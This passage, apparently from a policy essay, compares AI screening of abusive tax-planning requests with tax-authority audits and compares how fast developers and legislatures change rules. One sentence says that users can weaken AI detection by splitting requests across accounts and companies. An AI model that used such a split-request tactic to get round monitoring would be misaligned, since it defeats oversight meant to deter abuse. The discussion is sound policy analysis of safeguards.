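Tax authorities examine only a small share of arrangements, while an AI can easily apply a test to every request. In the earlier example, the authority found 200 of 1,000 abusive tax plans. An AI that saw every step of each plan and caught 90% of them would find 900. In the planner's formula, raising the chance of detection did more to deter abuse than raising the penalty, so wide coverage could partly make up for weak sanctions. This advantage shrinks if people split their requests among accounts and companies.

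Developers can also fix a test faster than a legislature can. Congress needed six years to limit syndicated easements. A developer can rewrite a rule, try it on thousands of stored conversations, and see how many honest users it would affect before adopting it. He et al. did a small version of this when they tested their revised rules on 5,000 conversations they had not used to write them.

But a developer can weaken a safeguard just as quickly. Anthropic backed away from its data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, because business customers objected. A legislature would probably have taken longer, giving people other than those customers more chance to argue for keeping the requirement.
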